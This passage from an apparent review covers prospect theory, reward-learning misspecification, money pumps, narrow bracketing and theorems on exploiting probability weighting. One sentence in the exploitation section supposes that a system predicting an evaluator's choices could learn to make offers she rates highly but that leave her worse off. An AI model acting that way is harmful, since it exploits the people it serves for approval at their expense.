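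Neither guarantee covers probability weighting. When the fast route would save half a unit of time at a 1% risk of collision, the evaluator is most likely to choose the slow route, although the fast one is better by her own values at the true odds. Skalse and Abate name prospect theory as a model for future work. The reverse case, in which the learner assumes prospect theory and the person departs from it, remains to be analysed. A developer who adopted the theory would need that analysis, because nobody follows the theory exactly.

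Those results establish only whether two reward functions are equivalent, so they cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Even with this measure, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can correspond to a distance of almost 1 for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality.

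Somebody who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like somebody who picks it 49.9% of the time, but the learner infers opposite rankings for them. If both are close to indifferent, neither loses much when the system gets their ranking wrong. But the same percentages could come from a person with a strong preference who chooses very noisily, and that person could lose much more.

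A wrong assumption about the odds, however small the error, also removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. For example, the fast route along a street might have a 1% chance of a collision. One reward function gives −100 for a collision and 0 for a clear trip, while another gives +98 for a collision and −2 for a clear trip. Both average −1, so a learner cannot distinguish them from behaviour at these odds. At a 2% chance, the first averages −2 and the second averages 0. A learner with slightly wrong odds may therefore choose a reward function that is badly wrong at the real odds.

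This theorem is the closest of these to probability weighting, because a person who treats a 1% chance as 4% resembles someone with wrong beliefs about the odds. The match is incomplete because prospect theory's weights depend on which outcomes are better or worse, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out. The example also suggests restricting the candidate reward functions, since no sensible developer would consider one that rewards collisions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a restriction might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function remains among the candidates.

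Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and would most probably have taken those actions, but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to depart from the learner's assumptions in this way.

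Hong and colleagues then prove that the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's actual and assumed behaviour. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. They give a navigation problem that violates the condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it.

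The divergence also has an upper bound when beliefs about the odds are wrong, but the bound is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, shifting one percentage point of probability gives a bound of 16. A model that assigned equal probability to all four actions would have a divergence of at most 1.39.

Their experiments are better evidence that moderate errors can be harmless. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the learner's model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards their actual play, the learner's error about their goal fell steadily. But the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the model improved by mixing in more of the players' real behaviour. Researchers refining a theory of choice have no such direct way to make it more accurate.

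Skalse and Abate raise two objections to Hong and colleagues' results. The measure of error can be tiny even for reward functions that rank everything in opposite orders, and the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. The two sets of results are compatible, because a learner with few unknowns and well-chosen data can still learn well with a somewhat wrong model, while one that considers every possible reward function has no such guarantee. This favours the trade-off method, which measures a few utilities with questions designed for them.

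### What behaviour cannot settle

A model that predicts people's choices perfectly may still be wrong about what is good for them. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences from the cars they buy and sell. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise revenue, cut pollution and make most citizens better off. The forecasts of revenue and pollution depend only on predicting correctly what people would do. The claim about welfare also depends on people buying the cars that are good for them. If buyers habitually underestimate what they will spend on petrol, that claim could be wrong even if the forecasts are right.

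Addiction raises the same problem. Bob smokes and would continue even if an effective treatment were available. A learner that models him as valuing smoking will predict his behaviour well in many kinds of circumstances, yet many people would say that he is addicted and doesn't value it. Others could reply that he does prefer to smoke and is wrong about his own preferences, and his behaviour fits both descriptions.

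Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, biases included. The learner sees only the actions. Whatever reward function one picks, some planner turns it into exactly those actions. An evaluator who refuses the fast route could be any of the following:

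- someone who distorts small chances and finds a collision as bad as losing 25 units of time
- someone who cares about nothing and acts this way regardless
- someone whose only reward comes from doing exactly what she does
- someone who loves collisions and always picks the option she likes least

Perfect knowledge of the evaluator's behaviour would not help, because the argument already assumes the learner has it. Nor can a system avoid large losses by acting cautiously, because every policy has some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

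Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running any planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An explanation in which the person values nothing and acts this way regardless adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so an explanation based on a person's true values is about as simple as one based on their exact opposite.

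The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible explanation has to contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but answer that such a language would be contrived. They also admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

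A more practical reply is that no developer searches through all possible planners. If a developer assumes that people prefer more money to less and choose by some form of prospect theory, most of the absurd explanations disappear, and the trade-off method can then measure utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about values or rationality that observation cannot supply. They hope that a small number will be enough. They argue that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. On this reading, their result does not rule out learning values from behaviour, but a developer has to choose some assumptions and defend them.

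The biases could also be learned from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how it becomes possible if either the person's rewards are already known on some tasks or she is assumed to be close to rational. For attitudes to risk, small money gambles could serve as the tasks with known rewards. The learner would estimate the probability weighting curve from them and apply it to choices about collisions. That works only if people weight probabilities the same way in both settings, which Oprea's results make doubtful.

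Even a curve that carried over perfectly would not show whether the evaluator misjudges the chances or cares about the risk itself, for example because she does not want to be responsible for gambling with someone's safety. Asking her would add information that her choices lack, but her answer may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that, like the common-ratio problem, can lead people to violate independence. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side.

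## Dominance, independence and consistency over time

Choice data cannot show whether an evaluator's probability weighting is a mistake, but an argument about consistency might. Some patterns of choice leave a person worse off whatever she values. The clearest example is choosing a lottery when another available lottery stochastically dominates it. Violations of independence are harder to show to be mistakes, because each choice can look sensible on its own. The usual argument against them relies on a series of choices and on contested assumptions about how a person should plan.

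### How separate weighting breaks dominance

Compare a 10% chance of $100 with a lottery that splits the prize, giving a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. The split lottery is worse, since half of the winning tickets pay a dollar less. Now set value equal to the amount of money and weight each probability separately, using Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains. To four decimal places, a 5% chance gets the weight 0.1316 and a 10% chance gets 0.1863, so the values are

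single prize: 0.1863 × 100 = 18.6

split prize: 0.1316 × 100 + 0.1316 × 99 = 26.2

The worse lottery gets a much higher value because the weighting curve is so steep near zero that two 5% chances together get more weight than one 10% chance.

The 1979 theory assumes that people discard obviously dominated options, which avoids the violation of dominance but creates a violation of transitivity. If the example also includes a sure $20, the person prefers the split lottery to the $20 (26.2 against 20) and the $20 to the single prize (20 against 18.6). But the person also prefers the single prize to the split lottery, because the dominance is obvious, so the three preferences form a cycle.

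Quiggin's rank-dependent weighting removes the error at its source. The $100 prize in the split lottery keeps its weight of 0.1316, but the $99 prize gets only the extra weight from raising the chance of winning from 5% to 10%:

split prize: 0.1316 × 100 + (0.1863 − 0.1316) × 99 = 18.58

The single prize again has the higher value, at 18.63. The reason is easier to see when the value is added up dollar by dollar, with each dollar weighted according to the chance of receiving it. Both lotteries give a 10% chance of receiving the first $99. The single prize also gives a 10% chance of the hundredth dollar, while the other lottery gives 5%, so their values differ only by the difference between those two weights. In general, a dominant lottery has at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance always gets a higher weight, so its total value cannot be smaller.

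### People who choose the dominated lottery

That guarantee is a virtue in a standard for good choices and a drawback in a description of real ones. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered 100 undergraduates this pair, among many others:

| Lottery | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 5% chance of $12 | 5% chance of $14 | 90% chance of $96 |
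| Dominated | 10% chance of $12 | 5% chance of $90 | 85% chance of $96 |

Both lotteries are variations on one with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. The dominant lottery replaces half of the $12 chance with a chance of $14. The dominated lottery replaces part of the $96 chance with a chance of $90. Of the 100 students, 73 chose the dominated lottery.

In three more pairs built in the same way, 61, 73 and 73 students chose the dominated lottery, for an overall rate of 70%. Forty-one students chose it all four times, and only nine never did. Carelessness alone does not explain these choices, because the students violated dominance only about 4% of the time when it was easy to see, with lotteries that differed in a single prize or probability.

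A learner cannot explain this result as noise. Any rank-dependent theory gives the dominant lottery a higher value, whatever the shape of its weighting curve, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the share choosing the dominated lottery will be below 50% for every positive β. With the 1992 parameters, Birnbaum and Navarrete calculate that the dominant lottery is worth $70.27 and the dominated one $69.73.

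Separate weighting, the method that Quiggin's rule replaced, correctly ranks the dominated lottery higher. With the same curve and value equal to money, it values the dominant lottery at 71.7 and the dominated one at 76.8. The dominated lottery splits its good prize into two parts, which each get extra weight, while the dominant lottery splits its bad prize. Birnbaum and Navarrete designed the pairs using a related model, which weights each branch of a lottery separately and gives worse outcomes additional weight. Before the experiment, this model predicted that the dominated lottery in the table would be worth over $6 more, and correctly predicting such an odd result is better evidence than fitting it afterwards.

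It is less clear how often people make such choices outside this recipe. Critics have objected that the questions were hypothetical, and Bernheim and Sprenger's participants did not make the dominated choices that separate weighting predicts. But the effect extends beyond one group of students. *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (Birnbaum, 2005) reports seven studies with 1,802 participants, in which the majority still violated dominance. The rate of violations varied systematically with the probabilities, which led Birnbaum to reject a rule-of-thumb explanation that had survived earlier tests.

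Most experiments on expected utility test only independence. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms together, person by person and without assuming any formula for utility. For the vast majority of participants, departures from independence were small compared with departures from dominance or from a complete and transitive ranking. Rank-dependent utility relaxes independence but keeps the other axioms. If these results apply to evaluators, a learner that used it would correct only the smaller part of expected utility's misfit.

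Unlike other questions, dominance questions let a developer measure an evaluator's errors separately from her values, because the developer knows which answer is wrong without knowing how the evaluator values money. Common-ratio questions cannot do this, because there is no agreement that either majority answer is a mistake.

### Why independence still fails

Quiggin's rule leaves the common-ratio reversal in place, because ranks make no difference to a lottery with a single prize. Independence requires that dividing both probabilities by four leave the ratio of their weights unchanged, but with the median weights the ratio changes. A weighting function that raised the probability to a power would keep the ratio constant. It would still violate independence in the test that Tversky and Kahneman gave to money managers, in which removing the same payment from both options reversed many people's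 choices. Only a linear weighting function satisfies independence in both tests, and it reduces the rule to expected utility.

The reversal does not violate dominance, because neither option dominates the other in either decision. A critic therefore has to show that the preferences conflict when the same person acts on all of them.

### The common-ratio money pump

Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if a draw succeeds, which has a 25% chance of happening. She ranks the options as the majority did in 1979, taking the sure $3,000 at high odds and the chance of $4,000 at low odds. A dealer makes her two offers:

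1. Before the draw, she can pay $50 to exchange her ticket for one that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the same draw succeeds. Her overall chance of $4,000 would be 20%, and she prefers that to a 25% chance of $3,000, so she pays.
2. If the draw succeeds, she can pay another $50 to exchange the 80% chance of $4,000 for $3,000 in cash. She prefers the sure sum, so she pays again.

If the draw fails, she has lost $50 instead of nothing. If it succeeds, she has $2,900 instead of $3,000. Either way, she is poorer than if she had refused both offers.

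The fees are small compared with how much more she values the options she prefers. If value equals money and she uses the median weights, she values the new ticket at 171 more than the old one, and the sure $3,000 at 570 more than the gamble. Even if she feels a $50 fee 2.25 times as strongly as a $50 gain, it counts for only 112.

The money pump works only if the evaluator values a two-stage ticket by its overall probabilities, ignores the later offer when considering the earlier one, and decides about the later offer based only on what can still happen.

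Many real people would escape the dealer because they break the assumption that people judge a lottery by its overall probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player would get either $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. Players had to choose before the game began. The overall chances were again 25% and 20%, yet 78% chose the $3,000. Someone who ignores the shared first stage would refuse the dealer's first offer, but a dealer could still reverse her preference by describing the same chances differently.

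### Foreseeing the second offer

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes several ways of handling a series of choices. A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the last. A naive chooser compares all the plans open to her and starts on the best one, without asking whether she will stick to it. Here the plan that looks best to her is to buy the $4,000 ticket and refuse to exchange it later. She buys the ticket, changes her mind after the draw and pays again, so the naive chooser does no better than the myopic one.

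A sophisticated chooser works backwards and predicts that she would take the $3,000 if the draw succeeded. Accepting the dealer's opening offer would therefore leave her with the ticket she already has, minus the fees, so she turns it down. She misses the chance of $4,000 that she would have preferred, but she loses no money to the dealer.

Gustafsson agrees that people who look ahead can avoid simple money pumps. He also holds that a money-pump argument is convincing only if the person knows in advance which offers are coming, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. His own argument therefore uses a money pump that works because the person looks ahead.

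In this version, she starts with the two-stage ticket for $4,000. If the draw succeeds, she will be free to exchange her 80% chance for $3,000 at no charge. Before the draw, a dealer offers to remove that option for $50. She reasons as follows:

- If she refuses, she will later take the $3,000, so she really has a 25% chance of $3,000, which she values at 872.
- If she pays, she keeps a 20% chance of $4,000, which she values at 1,043 before the fee.

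She pays, although she could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing the dealer and then declining the exchange. She ends up $50 poorer than if she had refused both offers, whatever the outcome of the draw and the gamble.

Some philosophers distrust arguments that reason backwards from the last choice, because they often assume that a person would still trust her own rationality after acting irrationally. This pump avoids the difficulty, since she has no more choices to make after paying the dealer. A defender could say that she was right to pay, because she could not make her later self decline the $3,000. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because they make her pay for protection against herself even though they never change. An expected-utility maximiser with unchanging preferences never needs such protection.

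The argument also does not depend on whether such dealers exist. Gustafsson's principle is that preferences that force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The argument is therefore a claim about rationality, not an estimate of what anyone would lose in practice.

Another of his constructions covers the managers who switched their choices about the Dow Jones index. Suppose a coin decides which bet a manager holds, and he can then pay a small fee to exchange it:

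| Coin and bet | Index gains under 30 or falls | Gains 30 to 35 | Gains over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, original bet | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Heads, after exchange | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Tails, original bet | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Tails, after exchange | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The 53% of managers who switched preferred the exchanged bet in both cases. Before the coin lands, however, the two original bets in each column give an even chance of the same two amounts as the two exchanged bets, so exchanging only adds the fees. A manager who foresaw this would pay a smaller sum in advance to avoid the fees, and so would still pay for something he could have kept for free. This argument also assumes that he respects dominance, because he has to prefer the same chances with a smaller fee.

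### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different response, resolute choice. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even where she would choose differently without the plan. She gets the lottery she wanted and wastes no money in either pump. In the common-ratio pump, she pays $50 for the $4,000 ticket and then refuses to exchange it. In Gustafsson's version, she refuses the dealer, declines the $3,000 and pays nothing.

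She rejects what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that a decision should depend only on what can still happen. After the draw, she still considers herself bound by the plan she made before it.

Gustafsson replies by asking how the plan is supposed to control her later choice. If she follows it although she now prefers the $3,000 to the gamble, she acts against her own preference. Before the draw, the plan gave her a better lottery than she would otherwise have had, but that advantage no longer helps her now that she can take the $3,000 instead.

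Adopting the plan may change her preferences, so that she now likes the gamble more. In that case she escapes by giving up the preferences that caused the trouble, which is the conclusion the money-pump argument supports. Or the plan may leave her unable to take the $3,000, though Gustafsson doubts that merely deciding something removes an ability. If she can bind herself, the description of the problem should include this as a further option, and its drawbacks could be large enough that she would not choose it.

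She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because merely having adopted a plan gives her no reason to follow it. He adds that calling it a higher-order preference for steadfastness makes no difference, since her preferences should already include everything she cares about. A milder rule, to follow a plan unless she prefers not to, would not help her, because after the draw she prefers not to follow it.

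These answers are persuasive against someone whose only reason for refusing $3,000 is that she said she would, but less so against resolute choice in general. The claim that she should act on her present preference between the remaining options is close to the principle McClennen denied, so his defenders can fairly ask for an independent reason to accept it.

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives defenders of preferences that violate independence a dilemma to put to their critics. A person's attitudes to lotteries are either part of what she ultimately wants or only a means to good outcomes. If they are part of what she wants, acting on them before and after the draw does not show that she has failed by her own standards. If they are only a means, she can avoid the costly choices without adopting preferences that obey independence.

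Gustafsson reads Thoma's objection as a conflict between two standards. Under one, a person should choose well given the lotteries open to her now, which supports working backwards from the last choice. Under the other, she should choose well given the lotteries open to her at the start, which supports criticising the result. After the draw, she cannot satisfy both. Gustafsson answers that her preferences are therefore irrational, because they force her to break a sound standard, and that the two standards never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. This answer works only for those who accept both standards as binding, and Thoma treats the conflict as a reason not to accept both.

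### Risks already survived

The economist Mark Machina also rejected looking only forward, but he did not ask anyone to act against her preferences. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argued that if a person's preferences violate independence, a risk she has already borne remains relevant and still affects how she ranks her remaining options.

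On this view, the woman who has survived a 75% chance of getting nothing still compares the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 as parts of the lotteries she faced before the draw, rather than as new options. She valued those lotteries at 872 and 1,043, so she still prefers the gamble and refuses to exchange it for the sure $3,000. Because her preferences before and after the draw agree, neither pump can start.

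In a familiar example, a mother has one sweet and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for the sweet than choose which child gets it. Once the daughter has won the toss, the mother doesn't want to toss again, even though the sweet and the children are the same as before, because the first toss gave both children a fair chance.

A defender of expected utility can accept the example by treating "the daughter gets the sweet after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "the daughter just gets it". Gustafsson allows outcomes to include facts about the past, provided it is rational to care about them. Caring about fairness to a child is clearly rational, but it is much less clear why narrowly avoiding a 75% chance of nothing should make someone willing to gamble with $3,000 that she could now have for certain. Gustafsson would count the chances she no longer faces as a sunk cost.

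Machina's view also makes choices hard to interpret. Everyone who answers a question about lotteries has already faced many risks, and anyone applying the view has to specify which of those risks still affect their preferences. A learner based on it would need data on the evaluator's history as well as her options.

The table shows how each chooser responds to the original pair of offers, where both exchanges cost $50.

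| Approach | Buys the $4,000 ticket? | Would exchange it after the draw? | Assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | None |
| Sophisticated | No | Yes | That she ignores later offers |
| Resolute | Yes | No | That only the remaining options bear on what she should do |
| Machina's | Yes | No | That past risks leave her preferences unaffected |

Gustafsson rejects a claim that comes before any of these, that the agent's original preferences were rational. All sides can accept the narrower point that someone who violates independence and decides by looking only forward can end up paying for what she could have kept. Whether this makes her preferences irrational depends on whether rationality requires looking only forward, which remains unsettled.

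### Separate decisions that combine badly

People can also do worse than they need to when nothing happens in sequence and no dealer charges a fee. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two decisions at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the two decisions, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is the same gamble plus $10 for certain. The stakes were hypothetical, but 60% made the equivalent choices with small amounts of real money.

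The parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 do not reproduce these observed choices. With the median parameters, the sure $240 has a value of 124 and the 25% chance of $1,000 has a value of 127, so the model predicts a narrow preference for the gamble in the first decision. The choices still fit the broader pattern behind prospect theory, in which people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. They also depend on people judging each decision separately, which is called narrow bracketing.

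Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). With small real stakes, 28% of participants chose the dominated combination. With large hypothetical stakes, the share was about 60%, both in the laboratory and in a survey of the American public. Between 40% and 50% of people still made dominated choices in other pairs of decisions, where the mistake cost $50 or $75 instead of $10.

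When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed participants the four possible combinations and asked them to pick one, the share who chose the dominated combination in the original problem fell to 0% in the laboratory and 6% in the survey. Most people evidently did not want the combination they had put together. This explanation does not fit one of the other problems, where showing the combinations lowered the share only from 50% to 29%. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they do not understand why.

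They also prove that the problem reaches far beyond prospect theory. The argument uses the risk premium, which is the difference between a lottery's average payout and the sure sum a person finds equally good. Suppose someone values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $40, a premium of $10. With $1,000 added to both prizes, she values the lottery at $1,048, a premium of only $2. Now give her two decisions, each with its own coin:

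- $41 for sure, or an even chance of $0 or $100. She takes the $41.
- $1,047 for sure, or an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. She takes the gamble.

Together, her choices pay $1,041 or $1,141 with equal chances. The opposite choices would have paid $1,047 or $1,147. She gave up $9 on average to avoid a risk in one decision and then refused to give up $3 to avoid the same risk in the other.

A person who judges decisions separately will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions if adding a fixed sum to every prize in some lottery changes her risk premium. Among expected-utility maximisers, only people with constant absolute risk aversion are exempt, because their risk premium never changes in this way. Obeying the independence axiom within each decision does not protect her, and the result still holds if she distorts probabilities. For most utility functions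 that economists use, the amount she can lose in two decisions grows without limit as the range of prizes widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that judging decisions separately to even a slight degree is enough to create the risk.

Their estimate that people make about 89% of decisions separately deserves more caution, because it comes from a statistical model, fitted to their data, that assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk. The theorem proves that damaging pairs of decisions exist but does not show how often people meet them.

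### What happens when a model scores one decision at a time

Most learned models of evaluators assign a value to each option in a single decision. A system that acts on those values behaves like a myopic chooser. If the model uses the median weights, it will approve both of the dealer's $50 exchanges, and both approvals will match what the evaluator would have said at the time. A sophisticated system would have to predict its own later scores, and a resolute one would have to store a plan and keep to it. The developer has to choose, because the fitted weights do not determine which kind of chooser the system should be.

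Accurate prediction does not prevent dominated combinations either. A model trained on the separate answers from 1981 could predict every majority choice correctly and still select a pair that is $10 worse than the alternative in every outcome. The evaluators' own judgement could be used to correct this, since nearly all of them reject that pair when they see the combinations.

The loss can be large even when no dominated option is chosen. The evaluator described earlier considers a collision as bad as losing 25 units of time, and will give up as much as one unit to avoid a 1% chance of a collision. Suppose the fast route carries that 1% risk and saves 0.9 units per trip, and a delivery robot has 100 trips to make. If the robot uses a model that scores each trip separately, it will take the slow route every time and lose 90 units. The fast route would lead to one collision on average, and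 there is a 98% chance that the collisions would be less bad than losing those 90 units.

The evaluator's own weights favour the fast route when she considers the 100 trips together. Applying the rank-dependent formula for losses to the total number of collisions gives a weighted disutility of about 27 units, compared with 99 when she judges the trips one by one. Both calculations use the same values and weighting curve, and differ only in how many trips she considers at once. A developer who collects judgements about single trips therefore needs to ask about whole schedules too, because the evaluator's answers about single trips don't show which of the two conclusions she would endorse.

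## How predictable departures from expected utility can be exploited

Probability weighting can cost an evaluator money in two ways. A system that predicts her choices may learn to make offers that she accepts or rates highly but that leave her worse off. A system that acts on her behalf may also copy her weighting and accept bad offers from other people. Unlike the losses in a money pump, few of these losses are certain in advance. Usually she pays too much for a chance, which counts as exploitation only if her weighting is a mistake rather than part of what she wants.

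### The price of a long shot

Suppose a ticket gives a 1% chance of $1,000, so that it pays $10 on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055. The ticket's certainty equivalent, meaning the sure sum that the evaluator finds exactly as good, is

0.055^(1/0.88) × $1,000 ≈ $37

She would therefore turn down $30 in cash to keep the ticket. She might pay less than $37 to buy it, because she may feel the price as a loss. With a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25, she would pay at most about $16, still well above $10.

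Now let the prize X grow and shrink the chance to 10/X, so that the ticket always pays $10 on average. For small probabilities, the weighting formula is close to p^0.61, so the value of the ticket is roughly

(10/X)^0.61 × X^0.88 = 10^0.61 × X^0.27

The gamble's value keeps rising because 0.61 is smaller than 0.88, so making the prize larger and less likely raises the prize's value by a greater factor than it lowers the probability weight. In dollars, the certainty equivalent grows roughly as X^0.31.

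| Prize | Chance | Certainty equivalent | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 | $37 | $16 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $81 | $33 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $341 | $136 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 million | $2,848 | $1,133 |

Every ticket in the table costs the seller $10 on average, but the buyer would pay any price for a ticket of this kind if the chance of winning were small enough. Prelec's weighting curve leads to the same conclusion, since it falls more slowly than any positive power of p as p, the chance of winning, shrinks.

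Tversky and Kahneman's data do not cover chances this small, but a seller can also raise the profit by increasing the amounts and keeping the chance of winning the same. The median value function has the same exponent for gains and losses, so multiplying every amount by 1,000 leaves the buyer's decision unchanged. If she would pay $15.50 for a 1% chance of $1,000, she would pay $15,500 for a 1% chance of $1 million, and the seller's average profit would rise from $5.50 to $5,500.

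### Profits without a limit

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a firm cares only about its average profit and can offer consumers any gamble. Under conditions that virtually all the formulas in the literature satisfy, the firm can make its average profit arbitrarily high. They also show that for any gamble there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. A monopolist therefore has no best offer, and competing firms can always improve on what is for sale, so the standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

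Loss aversion and the curved value function also affect these results. Liu, Miller and Psomas come closer to isolating probability weighting in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*. The buyer in their model values money in proportion to its amount, has no reference point and departs from expected utility only through a rank-dependent weighting curve. They show that a seller can still design a bet that attracts her despite an arbitrarily large average loss.

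For example, suppose she uses the median curve for gains and can take a bet with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 and a 99% chance of losing $58. The weights are 0.055 and 0.945, so the bet is worth slightly more than nothing to her:

0.055 × 1,000 − 0.945 × 58 ≈ 0.2

At the true odds, she loses $47 on average. Multiplying both amounts by any number multiplies the average loss and leaves the bet attractive.

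Some of these offers disappear if the buyer's value function levels off, so that no prize can be worth more to the buyer than some maximum. As the odds lengthen, the weight on winning shrinks towards zero, and eventually a larger prize can no longer make up for it, so the value of the $10 ticket falls. One of the tickets is then the most profitable for the seller, and the profit on it is limited.

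Sellers can make unbounded profits from bidders if there is a limit on how bad losses can feel. Hinnosaar's *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* describes an auction in which the highest bidder either gets the object for free or pays a very large sum, depending on the second-highest bid. If bidders' utility has a lower bound, for instance because they can declare bankruptcy, then raising an already enormous payment barely deters them. The seller can raise it while hardly reducing the chance that the winner has to pay it, so average revenue grows without limit. This result does not depend on probability weighting, since bidders in the basic version of the model maximise expected utility using undistorted probabilities.

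Hinnosaar knows of no seller who uses such an auction, and notes that buyers' budgets would limit the profit in practice. The theorems show that the formulas of prospect theory set no limit on what a buyer would agree to pay, but the theorems are a poor guide to what anyone would lose. The larger offers are also absurd enough to give a reason to doubt the formulas at extreme stakes and odds.

### The gambler who never stops

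A person can also lose everything through a series of small gambles that nobody designed to exploit her. Ebert and Strack's *Until the Bitter End* studies people who follow cumulative prospect theory and are naive in the sense used earlier, meaning that they do not foresee abandoning their plans.

They first show that such a person always finds some small, fair gamble attractive, as long as her probability weighting is strong enough compared with her loss aversion. The gamble has a small chance p of a gain and a large chance of a smaller loss. With λ as the loss aversion coefficient, the condition is that some p satisfies both

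w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

At p = 0.05 and λ = 2.25, the median weights pass both tests, because 0.132 is greater than 0.106 and 0.850 is less than 0.894. At p = 0.10, they fail the test for gains, because 0.186 is less than 0.200. Ebert and Strack put the highest probability at which such a gamble works at 7.2%, so the gambles do not need to be extreme long shots. Because the person strictly prefers taking the gamble to declining it, she will also accept a slightly unfair one.

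A $1 roulette bet on a single number is such a gamble. It wins $35 with a probability of 1 in 37 and otherwise loses the dollar, for an average loss of 2.7 cents. With the median parameters, the weighted gain of 2.18 exceeds the weighted loss of 2.02, so the typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's study should want to play.

Ebert and Strack's naive gambler plans to stop after a small loss and to continue if she wins. This plan appeals to her because it combines a likely small loss with a small chance of a large gain. After the small loss, however, another plan of the same kind looks better than stopping, so she carries on. The same happens after a win. In their main model, where wealth moves continuously and there is no deadline, she never stops, however unfavourable the odds. In a casino, she plays until she is bankrupt. If she owns an option to invest, she never uses it, even when doing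 so immediately would earn a profit.

A taste for risk alone would not produce this behaviour. Ebert and Strack prove that even a strongly risk-loving expected-utility maximiser, with an exponentially growing utility function, will stop if the odds are bad enough and the swings small enough. The behaviour also does not depend on the reference point, which can change over time.

Whether a naive gambler stops depends on the available gambles. In a 2012 model by the economist Nicholas Barberis, people make up to five bets at even odds. Naive gamblers typically plan to leave if they are losing, but end up staying when behind and leaving when ahead. Near the last round, they have too few bets left to combine into a long shot, so they may stop. When Ebert and Strack changed the chance of winning each bet from one half to 1 in 37, the gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters never stopped,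 whatever the number of rounds.

Azevedo and Gottlieb's result needs only a single gamble, so the consumer need not be naive, but the firm must be free to design the gamble and the consumer must be able to pay. Ebert and Strack's result requires no seller or huge prize, but it depends on the gambler repeatedly misjudging her own future choices, so it would not apply to someone who could commit to her first plan. Ebert and Strack treat their result mainly as a criticism of prospect theory. They call the theory's predictions "arguably too extreme" and note that versions without probability weighting predict trading behaviour more reasonably.

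### What limits the losses

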